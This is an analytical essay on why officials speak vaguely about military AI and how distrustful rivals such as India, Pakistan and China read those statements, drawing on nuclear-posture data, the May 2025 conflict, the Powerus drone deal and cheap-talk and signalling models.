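# Vague official statements about military AI and how sceptical rivals read them

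## The statements, the speakers and the nuclear setting

Ministers, generals and military spokesmen often announce that their armed forces will adopt artificial intelligence (AI), but they seldom say which system they mean, what it will do or whom it will be used against. At home, people take such a statement as a promise to modernise. A distrustful neighbour has more at stake, because its analysts must plan for either software that orders spare parts or a weapon that picks its own targets, without being able to ask which one the speaker means. India and Pakistan are the clearest case, with China as a third party, because India disputes its borders with both Pakistan and China, and all three hold nuclear weapons.

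The invented ministerial statement "Our forces will use artificial intelligence to meet every threat" is vague, meaning that no sharp boundary separates what it covers from what it does not. A hearer cannot tell which system the minister has in mind, since people apply the words "artificial intelligence" to both maintenance schedulers and drones that hunt for radars. The task is also unspecified. "Will use" could refer to next month or to the 2040s, and "every threat" could include a smuggler, a neighbour's army or that neighbour's missiles. Nor can the hearer tell how much control humans would have. An officer might approve each step, watch and interrupt, or have no part once the machine is running. If each of these five gaps had only three plausible fillings, the sentence would still have 243 versions. Most would be unremarkable, but a few would cause trouble.

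Six military uses of AI cover most of what the minister might mean:

- Logistics: predicting which parts will fail and where fuel and ammunition should go.
- Surveillance: sorting images, radar tracks and intercepted messages for an analyst's attention.
- Decision support: recommending targets or courses of action to a commander, who makes the choice.
- Cyber operations: finding weaknesses in an opponent's networks, or repairing one's own.
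- Autonomous weapons: selecting and attacking targets without a further human order.
- Nuclear command: working inside the networks that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces.

The last of these is the most alarming and the hardest for outsiders to see. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) report that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, despite the secrecy around them. They assume that it mostly does support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has little part in launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis. A rival's planner could make the more pessimistic assumption that AI has a larger part in these decisions.

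### Three nuclear-armed neighbours

India has territorial disputes and a history of war with both of its nuclear-armed neighbours, as The African's *Unpacking India's Evolving Nuclear Strategy Amidst Regional Threats* (2026) points out. The quarrel with Pakistan centres on Kashmir, where the Line of Control, a military boundary, separates the two armies. The quarrel with China concerns a long Himalayan frontier, where more than twenty soldiers died in 2020. Nobody fired a gun, and most of them died from blows, falls and cold, according to *Four Days in May* (2025), a study by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. China also supplies Pakistan with modern fighters, air-to-air missiles and air defences, so Indian officers have to consider both neighbours together.

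Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China held about 620 nuclear warheads, India about 190 and Pakistan about 170. Over the previous year, China had added about 20 and India a few, while Pakistan's total had not changed. *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (Telangana Today, September 2026) gives the same figure for India, citing the Federation of American Scientists, and adds that 30 of the warheads are for new missiles still in production. The matching figures are weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Kristensen directs the federation's nuclear research.

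The balance depends on more than numbers. Analysts long believed that India and China kept their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which gave other states some warning of a nuclear strike. Kristensen and Korda now think India may have started putting a few warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols, and China may have deployed up to 34 with its operational forces. All three states also field missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

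India, China and Pakistan have declared different policies on using nuclear weapons first. India has promised since 1999 not to do so. SIPRI records that India qualified the promise in 2003 by reserving the right to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack with other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical weapons. China has pledged no first use since its first nuclear test in 1964. Pakistan refuses to make such a pledge. Its officials left the question open for years, until Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the authority in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy". In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) set that remark beside Pakistan's doctrine of "full spectrum deterrence", which involves weapons ranging from small battlefield warheads to missiles that can reach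 all of India, and the freedom to target cities, nuclear forces or armies.

Delhi and Islamabad lie about 690 kilometres apart, a distance a ballistic missile could cover in a little over six minutes. This figure comes from the formula √(2*R*/*g*), which gives the approximate flight time in seconds on the path that needs the least energy, where *R* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time for which the engine burns, so the result is only a rough estimate. A missile flying between Russia and the United States needs about half an hour. In South Asia, officers would have only a few minutes to detect a launch, work out what it was and reach a decision.

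### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role and called the attack a false flag operation (McClafferty, *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, 2026). On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, and the two sides then exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. Indian strikes reached air and missile bases that, according to Kristensen and Korda, have nuclear missions. The two governments dispute the casualties, the aircraft losses and how the ceasefire came about. For the first night, Pakistan reported 40 civilians killed and India reported more than 100 terrorists killed. By the end of May Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, and by August 2026 its military was claiming eight aircraft (Pakistan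 Link, *India's Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers*, 2026). India at first declined to comment on its losses. Its Chief of Defence Staff later admitted some but gave no number, which *The Stimson Center Report and the Shattered Indian Narrative*, a partisan pro-Pakistan piece in South Asia Times, emphasises. India's air chief claimed that India had destroyed six Pakistani aircraft (Kadidal, *Six Pakistan aircraft destroyed during May conflict, says IAF air chief*). Outside estimates of India's losses are lower than Pakistan's. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* puts them at two fighters, maybe three, and the Stimson Center study at up to four. President Trump says that the United States mediated the ceasefire, while India insists that the two countries arranged it between themselves. Officials have also made claims about AI's role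 in the fighting.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe, even if neither wants a war. Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, is an example. Pakistani officials came to believe that India had a plan, which they called "cold start", for fast conventional attacks on Pakistan that would stop short of provoking a nuclear reply. Kidwai put the force at eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, attacking within two to four days. Pakistan responded with low-yield battlefield nuclear weapons, which Kidwai presented as a way to prevent a war. American officials feared that these weapons would lower the threshold for nuclear use. Kristensen and colleagues still describe cold start as an alleged plan, which would mean that Pakistan built a new class of nuclear weapon to counter something India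 may not have intended.

A nuclear build-up that begins with China's worries can lead India to expand its arsenal, which in turn worries Pakistan. China's new deployments seem meant to strengthen its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. India has put more of its effort into longer-range missiles that appear to be for use against China. Pakistan then has to consider a larger Indian arsenal, whatever the reason for it, and Kristensen and colleagues expect Pakistan's stockpile to level off only if India does not greatly expand its nuclear or conventional forces.

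McClafferty adds two habits of mind that make the dilemma worse. The first, which comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that leaders see their own side as peaceful and defensive, so they do not notice that others find them threatening. The second is the "inherent bad faith" model, under which an observer assumes malice even when the other side acts cautiously. Together, they make unclear language dangerous in itself, because the observer takes the lack of clarity as confirmation of hostile intent. A minister who thinks of his country as the injured party could say the invented sentence to reassure his voters and never suspect that a general across the border was interpreting its gaps in the worst possible way. McClafferty's evidence for such habits is 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. The interviews are good evidence of how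 the two policy communities think, but weaker evidence of what the leaders thought during those four days.

One episode from the fighting does show this pattern. India reported a Pakistani drone and missile attack on the night of 7 May and struck air defence sites the next morning, describing its response as equal in kind and intensity. Pakistan's spokesmen denied any such attack. According to the Stimson Center study, the Pakistani public therefore saw India's strikes as fresh aggression rather than a measured reply. Even Pakistanis who believed the Indian account may have thought that strikes on Lahore and Karachi, their two largest cities, went well beyond a reply in kind.

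### Capability and intention

A state's capabilities are what its forces could do, and its intentions are what its leaders plan to do with those forces. Capabilities usually take years to build, and they leave traces such as launch sites, test flights and contracts. Intentions exist in a few people's heads, and those people can change them overnight. India's no-first-use pledge describes an intention, while its submarine patrols are a capability that would serve the government whether it kept or dropped the pledge. In the invented sentence, the minister declares an intention to acquire a capability but specifies neither, so both are awkward to assess.

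Visible damage also leaves open whether a strike was deliberate. During the May 2025 conflict, local people filmed what looked like an explosion at the Kirana Hills, near the Pakistani air base at Sargodha. The hills have long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme, and Kristensen and colleagues describe underground entrances there that may be used to handle weapons and missiles. India's air operations chief denied hitting the hills. The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026) reported an explanation that General Anil Chauhan, India's retired Chief of Defence Staff, gave in August 2026. He said India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle while they search for a target, to look for radars around Sargodha. They could fly for about two hours, and one that found no target may have come down on a hill. Pakistan's Foreign Office rejected the account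 and said that no strategic asset had been harmed.

Chauhan's version is plausible, and Kristensen and colleagues had already suggested that the explosion might have been unintentional. But it came fifteen months after the explosion. To a Pakistani officer watching the smoke in May 2025, a stray drone, a deliberate warning and the start of a counterforce strike (an attack meant to destroy nuclear weapons before their owner can use them) would have looked much the same from the ground.

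Counting capabilities is not always easy either. Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (November 2026) reported that a trade directory now listed 32 active Indian Rafale fighters, down from 35, and seven Pakistani Erieye radar aircraft, down from nine. The drop revived the argument about who had lost what but cannot settle it, because an aircraft can also leave an active list through an accident or a long repair. Software is much harder for outsiders to count, because they cannot photograph it on a runway as they can an aircraft.

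### Who speaks and who reads

A statement's weight depends partly on the speaker. In 2008 Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, said he was against nuclear warfare altogether. Listeners took this for a no-first-use policy, and his own military pushed back. On 10 May 2025 the prime minister reportedly convened the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. The defence minister first played the meeting down, then claimed it had never happened. Much of what outsiders know about Pakistan's doctrine comes from retired officers such as Kidwai, who speak in a personal capacity, so listeners must guess how far they speak for the state.

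The readers differ at least as much. Intelligence services have the most evidence, because they can compare a minister's statement with intercepted messages, satellite images and informants' reports, but they publish the least. On 9 May 2025, before the heaviest exchange of the India-Pakistan conflict, Vice President J.D. Vance phoned India's prime minister because of what American officials called alarming intelligence. That intelligence has not been made public, but the Stimson Center study suggests it concerned preparations to launch conventional missiles or some change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

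Military planners matter because how they read a statement affects which weapons are built and what orders are given. Their job encourages sceptical reading, which means taking a statement in the most threatening sense its words allow, because missing a real threat may lose a war, while preparing for an imaginary one only costs money. Kidwai, for example, gave a precise count of the Indian brigades in an attack plan that outsiders still call alleged, and that count helped to justify a missile.

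Think tanks lack secret sources, but they explain how they reach their conclusions. Kristensen and colleagues check government statements against press reports, industry publications and commercial satellite images, and say they have less confidence in their Pakistani estimates than in those for most other nuclear states. They warn that Indian officials' remarks about Pakistan's arsenal are often politically motivated. Some of their best evidence comes from routine documents, such as the notices for repair contracts that the Pakistan Air Force and the military's engineers published after the May fighting. These revealed which bases had been damaged, although spokesmen had admitted little.

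Press reports appear soonest but deserve the least weight on their own. Kristensen and colleagues find that Indian media exaggerate or minimise Pakistan's arsenal to suit the audience, and that Pakistani media embellish it. But officials read newspapers too. A week after the ceasefire, the Economic Times ran a story on India's use of Harop and Heron drones under a headline that began "AI warfare is here". DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a digest from the Indian government's defence research organisation, included the story.

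## Why officials speak about military AI in broad terms

A minister who says "Our forces will use artificial intelligence to meet every threat" could be more specific. His reasons for being vague matter to a rival, because a government could make the same statement whether it is hiding a weapon or has no plan.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and secrecy

The phrase "artificial intelligence" is vague because it has no precise boundary. Software that learns to recognise tanks from photographs clearly counts, but a maintenance program that follows rules an engineer wrote by hand could be classified either way. More facts about the program would not settle the question, so somebody has to decide whether the term covers it.

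An ambiguous statement has two or more distinct meanings, and the hearer must choose between them. When a minister says his forces will use AI "to meet every threat", he may mean that his forces as a whole will meet every threat and that AI will help somewhere. Or he may mean that AI will take part in the response to each threat, including an incoming nuclear missile. This ambiguity could cause trouble, and he could remove it by saying which he meant.

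A general term clearly applies to many cases without identifying which one the speaker means. If a minister says that "our forces" will get AI software, the phrase clearly covers the army, the navy and the air force, but listeners can't tell which of them will get it. Much of what the minister leaves open, such as the date and the degree of human control, is general in the same way, and more detail would settle it.

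Secrecy means withholding something one knows. A minister who speaks broadly about military AI may be leaving out a signed contract for drones that hunt radars, or there may be no contract. His words are the same in both cases, so a rival needs other evidence to tell whether he is hiding something. Precise statements can hide things too. A minister who announces forty drones for flood relief may be telling the truth while leaving out four hundred others.

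### More than one audience

Officials may use broad wording because they have several audiences and want different things from each. The economics paper *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows a fact that two listeners do not. The fact has two possible values. After hearing the speaker, each listener chooses between two actions, and the speaker cares about both choices. The speaker's statements are cheap talk, meaning that he loses nothing by making them and nobody can check them.

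Suppose the minister's new system is either modest, such as a program that orders spare parts, or potent, such as a weapon. Let *v* be what he gains if voters believe the truth about it rather than the opposite, and let *w* be what he gains if the rival does. A negative value means he would prefer that listener to be wrong. When he speaks privately to voters, he is credible only if *v* is at least zero whether the system is modest or potent. The same condition applies to *w* when he speaks privately to the rival. A public statement reaches both, so he is credible if *v* + *w* is at least zero in each case.

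Suppose an official wants voters to think a system is potent. His gain from being honest with them, *v*, is −2 if the system is modest and +3 if it is potent. He wants the rival to relax, so his gain from being honest with the rival, *w*, is +3 if the system is modest and −2 if it is potent. In private, neither audience could believe him, because he would tell voters the system was potent and the rival that it was modest, whatever the truth. In public, both audiences hear the same statement, and *v* + *w* is +1 in either case, so he does better by being honest and both can believe him. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. But if voters matter more to him, and *v* for a modest system drops to −4, the sum for a modest system is −1. He would then call the system potent whether or not it was, and listeners would learn nothing from his public statements.

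A second audience can also prevent honest communication that would have been possible in private. A minister may have good reason to be honest with a closed parliamentary committee but strong reasons to mislead a rival state. He will then give the committee details but speak in generalities at a press conference, where the rival is also listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest that fully public treaty talks could leave only "vacuous posturing" for the same reason.

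Sometimes a speaker does best by saying nothing to any audience. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a government that will build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and wants residents of both to keep investing in their homes. If it doesn't reveal the route, they may all do so. India is in a similar position with Pakistan and China. If a new system is meant for only one border, not saying which might make both rivals more careful. But both might also buy more weapons, in which case India would have been better off naming the border.

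Broad statements can still be informative. Farrell and Gibbons cite work by the economist Jeremy Stein on the US central bank, whose claims about future policy can be credible but not completely precise. Markets may believe a range when they would not believe an exact figure. Similarly, "We are spending seriously on AI" might be the most a minister could say and still be believed.

The basic idea has some experimental support. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* reports a laboratory game with one speaker and several listeners, and found clear evidence that adding an audience changed the communication between the speaker and the original listener. The experiment cannot show how strongly this effect applies to defence ministers.

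### Detail that helps the rival prepare

A government that boasts about a secret capability may lose it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) studies capabilities that depend on a weakness in the opponent's forces, such as a software flaw. Mentioning the flaw lets the opponent repair it, but keeping quiet leaves the opponent unaware of what it faces and with no reason to be deterred.

In a 2021 podcast from the journal International Security, Long said that whether a state should reveal a capability depends largely on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how quickly the opponent could fix the weakness the capability exploits. A state can talk freely about a capability that has substitutes and would take the opponent years to counter, but it should keep quiet about a unique one that a quick software patch could defeat. Mixed cases are harder to judge. A state that reveals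 a capability in a crisis may gain only a couple of years before the opponent fixes the problem and can reopen the dispute.

The main case in this work is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, tracking these submarines gave the United States its best warning of war. It guarded this ability closely because it thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness, but John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviets then built missiles with much longer ranges so that their submarines could stay near home. By the 1980s the Americans could find the submarines again, and this time they were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones. Admirals discussed the subject openly, even in testimony to Congress, hoping to persuade Moscow that it could not catch up. Long thinks this worked fairly well.

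Much military AI probably has to be closely guarded, because a rival who learned what a target-recognition program looks for might be able to change its camouflage within weeks. Yet ministers still talk about AI in public. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a state can announce what its forces can do, such as hit ships from a certain distance, while hiding the technical data on the missile and its sensors. Holmes thinks China does this with its new destroyers, which look like American ones but whose electronics outsiders cannot judge. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, extends the question of what to reveal to AI-powered systems, and also describes China and Russia as disclosing advanced capabilities selectively.

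The middle course, however, explains only part of the minister's wording. Holmes's navy makes a definite claim about how far away it can hit a ship, while the minister doesn't claim any definite ability. Naming a task such as "spotting aircraft sooner" would have revealed very little about the engineering, so a wish to protect technical secrets explains why the minister gave no specifications better than it explains why the minister named no task.

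### Doubt as a deterrent

Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he rejected a suggestion that the regime remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use the episode to introduce a model of "deterrence by doubt".

In the model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that can try to build its own. The attempt costs money and may fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and finally the big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove who does not want to attack, a hawk who attacks anyway, or an opportunist who attacks unless the risk of meeting advanced weapons is too high. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", which here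 means likely to do something like sharing the weapons with terrorists. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If inspections always reveal the truth, an opportunist will attack a small power that turns out to be unarmed. The small power therefore always tries to arm.
2. If the small power refuses inspections, the opportunist has to guess. Some opportunists stay away, so even an unarmed state gets some protection.
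3. This protection makes weapons less worth buying. Unless they are cheap, an ordinary leader now tries to get them only some of the time.
4. He cannot give them up altogether. If opportunists knew that ordinary leaders never armed, they would have no reason to hold back.
5. A leader who does have weapons also stays quiet, because showing them might convince the big power that he is the crazy type and bring on an attack.

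Leaving the crazy type aside, suppose the big power would lose 10 if it faced advanced weapons, and it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the small power has them. Its expected loss is 3, so it attacks only if it stands to gain more than 3. An opportunist that would gain 2 does not attack, even if the small power has no such weapons. One that would gain 5 attacks, and if the small power does have the weapons, the opportunist ends up 5 worse off than if it had done nothing. An inspection would have prevented that attack. Doubt therefore prevents some attacks on unarmed small powers but causes some on armed ones, and the small power benefits only if the first effect is larger. The big power can benefit too, because fewer small powers arm.

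The model fits the minister's sentence only loosely. In the model, a state creates ambiguity by refusing inspectors rather than by speaking in broad terms, and inspectors could not establish what military software can do as clearly as they could establish whether a state has nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan also already have nuclear weapons, so neither matches the model's unarmed state. As in the model, though, doubt about military AI seems to deter rivals only if the state sometimes has the capability. If a ministry talked about AI for ten years without fielding any, its neighbours would stop worrying.

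The abstract of *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a related model with two adversaries, one that would attack a state if the state were weak and another that would strike first if the state were growing strong. Since appearing either weak or strong is dangerous, the state may keep its capacity unclear, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

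### Budgets, prestige and missing plans

Officials who talk about AI may have a domestic audience in mind. Armed services compete for money, and "artificial intelligence" sounds better in a budget speech than "a new parts database". Officials may also use the term for prestige. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae in plain view on deck, while American ships kept better missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable than they were, and a speech about AI can likewise make a military look stronger than it is.

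A government can deter rivals by leaving them unsure what weapons it has, but this conflicts with the wish for prestige. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state gains prestige from weapons only if people know about them, so a government that badly wants prestige will not keep its arsenal unclear for long.

Officials may speak in broad terms because they have no settled plan. A minister may have a strategy paper and some hopes, but no chosen system, supplier or date. Broad wording is then accurate, since nothing more exact is true yet. A rival will find this explanation the hardest to accept, because a government with a secret plan would also decline to give details.

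### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Several audiences | The speaker gives details in closed meetings, or changes the wording for different listeners | The same broad wording appears even in private records |
| Detail would help the rival | Tests or contracts predate the statement, and officials release details once the rival can no longer make use of them | The missing details are ones the rival already knows |
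| Doubt deters | Officials refuse to deny a capability they lack, and private records give deterrence as the reason | The government volunteers proof of what it has or lacks |
| Budgets or prestige | Statements cluster around budgets, elections and arms fairs, and dwell on being "first" | Officials avoid publicity, or the money was already secure |
| No settled plan | Tenders and budget lines are missing, and officials contradict one another | A dated contract or trial from before the statement comes to light |

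A speech may be vague for more than one reason, and the best evidence of those reasons tends to come late. Outsiders learned what Saddam had told his inner circle only after the war his policy was meant to prevent. Tenders, contracts and company announcements appear sooner and are often all that a neighbour's analysts can get.

### The Field Marshal and the drone company

On 16 September 2026 Pakistan's military chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, met a delegation from the American company POWERUS. The state broadcaster, Radio Pakistan, covered the meeting in a four-sentence article, *Field Marshal stresses tech innovation for national security* (2026). According to the article, the two sides discussed trends in defence technology and possible cooperation in "defence procurement, production and capacity building", and Munir stressed the importance of "technological innovation and advanced solutions"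 for national security. The article describes POWERUS as a specialist in defence and critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention AI or drones.

"Advanced solutions" is vague because no clear line separates them from ordinary ones. "Capacity building" is ambiguous because it could mean training people or building factories. "Defence procurement" is merely general and covers everything from boots to missiles. Shahid (2026), in *US Drone Maker Powerus Signs MOU with Pakistan Army, Gets Initial Order*, points out that the military's statement also did not mention a memorandum of understanding with Powerus. On the same day, the company's co-founder, Brett Velicovich, told Reuters that it had signed the memorandum with the Pakistan Army and that it included an initial drone-related order. According to Geo News' *Pakistan Army, US drone maker Powerus sign MoU including initial order* (2026), he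 would not give details, citing security, or the value of the order, citing confidentiality.

Pakistan's army had several audiences to consider, and Munir could praise innovation without drawing attention to the company's links to India, Israel and the Trump family. *Pakistan’s new drone deal is with Trump-backed firm also selling to India* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reposted by Dominican Republic Post, reports that less than three months earlier the company had given an Indian manufacturer the exclusive right to make and sell its drone interceptors in India. One of the company's co-founders is an Israeli military veteran, and Pakistan does not recognise Israel. Two of President Trump's sons are investors, which may have made the meeting attractive to a government seeking better relations with Washington.

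Another likely reason for the broad language is that the plan was unfinished. The company said that the memorandum created no obligation to buy anything and would be subject to American law and government approval. It also said that a separate order from the Ministry of Defence was "limited". The need to protect technical secrets seems a weaker explanation. Bilal Khan, founder of the defence news platform Quwa, told Al Jazeera that Pakistan already makes, or could make, every drone the company had shown. If that is right, India would have learned little from a list of models, although the numbers and intended uses might still be sensitive.

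Newspapers soon filled in what the official text left out. The next day, Daily Pakistan ran the headline *Pakistan turns to US Drone Powerhouse POWERUS in push for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). In India, Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) called it Munir's "secret deal" with America for lethal drones, though it asked in its summary how Pakistan might use them on its western border, away from India. By October, the Indian news agency IANS wrote of "serious implications for regional security" in *US firm offers to supply Ukrainian drones to Pakistan* (2026). The omission of the memorandum partly justifies the word "secret". The disclosed facts do much less to justify "autonomous warfare", because an order for unmanned aircraft does not show how much the aircraft will do without a pilot.

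### A language model in a yearbook

*Pakistan Says It Has Built Its Own AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pakistan's Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication announced a home-grown large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in its *Year Book 2024-25* (MoITT, 2026). According to Faisal, the entry omits the model's name, size, languages and purpose, and does not say whether the developers built it from scratch.

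The project may already have been public. In October 2024 the mobile operator Jazz announced a Pakistani language model with the National University of Sciences and Technology (NUST) and a government technology board. The Express Tribune's *First local Large Language Model to be developed* (2024) described it as a tool for government agencies, businesses and citizens, and quoted the IT minister. By the following summer it had become an embarrassment. Dawn's *IT ministry faces grilling over ‘selective’ AI collaboration* (2025) reports that senators asked why other companies and universities had no chance to take part. Profit's *Senate panel criticizes IT ministry for selective collaboration* reports that the ministry's top civil servant replied that Jazz and NUST had started the project independently and paid for it without public funds.

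If the yearbook means this model, the word "developed" overstates the project's progress. ProPakistani's *Jazz’s Lead in Developing Pakistan’s First Indigenous LLM is Inclusive and Proactive* reported in August 2025, two months after the end of the financial year that the yearbook covers, that the project was still collecting data and doing pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of raw text. The ministry would also have been claiming credit for a project that it had described to senators as a private venture, as one would expect from a speaker with several audiences. But the link is unproven, as Faisal says the yearbook does not connect its model to the Jazz project or to Buraq, an Urdu model that the government unveiled in October 2026.

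The ministry's vagueness seems more likely to reflect a wish for prestige or an unfinished plan than a hidden weapon. The ministry is civilian, and nothing in Faisal's account suggests a military use for the model, though an Indian planner could still imagine one, such as sorting intercepted messages. Faisal points out that a public demonstration, a technical description or a stated purpose would show what the ministry has. Any of these would be easy to provide if the model works.

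### Putin and the "ruler of the world"

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students about AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." This is the best-known official remark about AI and power, and it mentions no specific weapon or plan. People have quoted it ever since as a statement of Russian ambition, but it could also be a prediction or a warning, and the sentence alone does not show which. AIwire's *Putin* (2017) noted that the "leader" might be a company, a country or a region such as the European Union.

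Putin said the famous sentence during a televised open lesson that the Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch, according to GantNews. He began by calling AI the future of all humankind, not only of Russia, and said that it brought huge opportunities as well as threats that were hard to foresee. After that sentence, he said that it would be better if nobody gained a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead, "we will share our technology with the rest of the world", as it already did with nuclear technology. The Associated Press report, which Fox News (2017) carried, translates the point about monopoly more forcefully, as "strongly undesirable".

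People who quoted the passage often left out the ending. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), a scholarly article, opens with the passage and includes its mention of opportunities and threats, but stops at "ruler of the world". Its readers see a president describing a prize, but not his objection to anyone winning it outright. Some news outlets went further and reported that Russia would use AI to take over the world. Fortune (2017) corrected that claim within days.

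The full passage is milder than the famous line, but a suspicious listener could still find reasons to distrust it. Putin gave up nothing by offering to share, and the offer applied only if Russia was already ahead. Nuclear technology was an odd comparison to reassure people with, because a country can export power stations and keep its warheads. SBS's *Putin* (2017) reports that in the same talk he predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had lost would have "no other choice but to surrender".

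## What a rival can infer from words and from missing details

Putin's listeners could not check his offer to share Russia's technology, and he could have gone back on it with little consequence. A rival who hears a minister say "Our forces will use artificial intelligence to meet every threat" is in much the same position. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little asks why anyone would listen to a speaker who they know is trying to change their beliefs or behaviour. Most of the answers depend on whether a dangerous government and a harmless one would say or do different things.

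### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about a state. A signal is a word or act that a sender chooses in order to change what an observer believes. An index is evidence the observer trusts because the sender could not easily fake it. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as behaviour too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. The minister's sentence is a signal, while the repair notices Pakistan's air force published after the fighting of May 2025 were an index, because the air force needed contractors and had to tell them where the work was.

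Snyder treats signals and indices as an early version of "cheap talk" and "costly signals", but the two pairs of terms match only loosely. A government sends a costly signal for an observer to see, and nobody wrote the repair notices for readers in Delhi. Evidence of that kind is most valuable while the sender isn't thinking about other readers. Once Pakistan's engineers know that foreign researchers collect their tenders, they can publish fewer of them, or add a few for bases that need no repairs.

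Indices of military AI might include orders for computer chips, job advertisements for radar specialists or a new training course for drone crews. These would show activity, but often not its purpose. Acts also become poorer evidence of intention when a machine makes the final decision. An observer who infers a commander's aims from a strike assumes that someone chose the target. If General Chauhan is right that a drone found no radar and came down on the Kirana Hills, nobody chose to hit them. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues more generally that states could find it harder to send and read signals as machines take over more of their decisions.

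### What cheap talk can convey

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, a sender knows a fact, a receiver acts on what the sender says, and their interests differ by some fixed amount.

Suppose the danger from a new AI system lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The rival wants its preparations to match the danger, but the minister wants the rival to prepare 10 points less than that. He therefore can't credibly give an exact figure. If the true figure were 60, he would say 50. Once the rival learned to add 10, he would say 40, and so on.

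Two broad statements can still be credible. Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 100, and "modest" means anything below 70 and "serious" anything above it. A rival who hears "modest" prepares for the midpoint, 35, and one who hears "serious" prepares for 85. A minister whose system stands at exactly 70 would like the rival to prepare for 60. Both responses are 25 points away from that, so he has no reason to prefer either word. A minister with a less dangerous system does better by saying "modest", and one with a more dangerous system does better by saying "serious", so each has a reason to tell the truth.

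How much the minister can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. If he wanted only 5 points less preparation than the danger warranted, he could make three grades of statement. If he wanted 25 points less, the boundary would reach the top of the scale and his words would carry no information. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) summarises this research as showing that costless messages can be more precise when interests are closer, and that two players with wholly opposed interests can tell each other nothing. India's and Pakistan's interests are not wholly opposed, since neither country gains from a nuclear war that starts by mistake. Some of their vague statements could therefore be as precise as honest statements between them can be.

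Cheap talk can also fail if the rival ignores everything the minister says. The minister then has no reason to choose his words with care, so the rival is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a "babbling" equilibrium, a stable situation in which the words carry no information. Trager notes that models of this kind always have one. Two governments that have stopped listening to each other could stay in this state for a long time, even if both would gain from leaving it.

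### How far a statement should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For hostile intent *H* and evidence *E*, with "ordinary" meaning a state that is modernising its forces and has no plan to attack, the rule is:

*P*(*H* given *E*) = *P*(*E* if hostile) × *P*(*H*) ÷ [*P*(*E* if hostile) × *P*(*H*) + *P*(*E* if ordinary) × *P*(ordinary)]

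Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its neighbour is hostile, and the neighbour's minister then makes his statement about AI. The rival thinks that 90 per cent of hostile states would say such a thing, and so would 80 per cent of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 states like this neighbour, 400 would be hostile, and 360 of those would make the statement. Of the 600 ordinary states, 480 would make it. So 360 of the 840 states making the statement would be hostile, and the rival's estimate should rise from 40 per cent to only 43 per cent.

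Now suppose the neighbour takes a costly step, such as keeping new drone units and their crews at the border for months. If 60 per cent of hostile states would do this and only 10 per cent of ordinary ones, 240 hostile states and 60 ordinary ones would take the step, and the belief should rise to 0.80. The step is much stronger evidence than the statement, even though fewer hostile states would take it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages. That ratio is 6 for the step and 1.125 for the statement.

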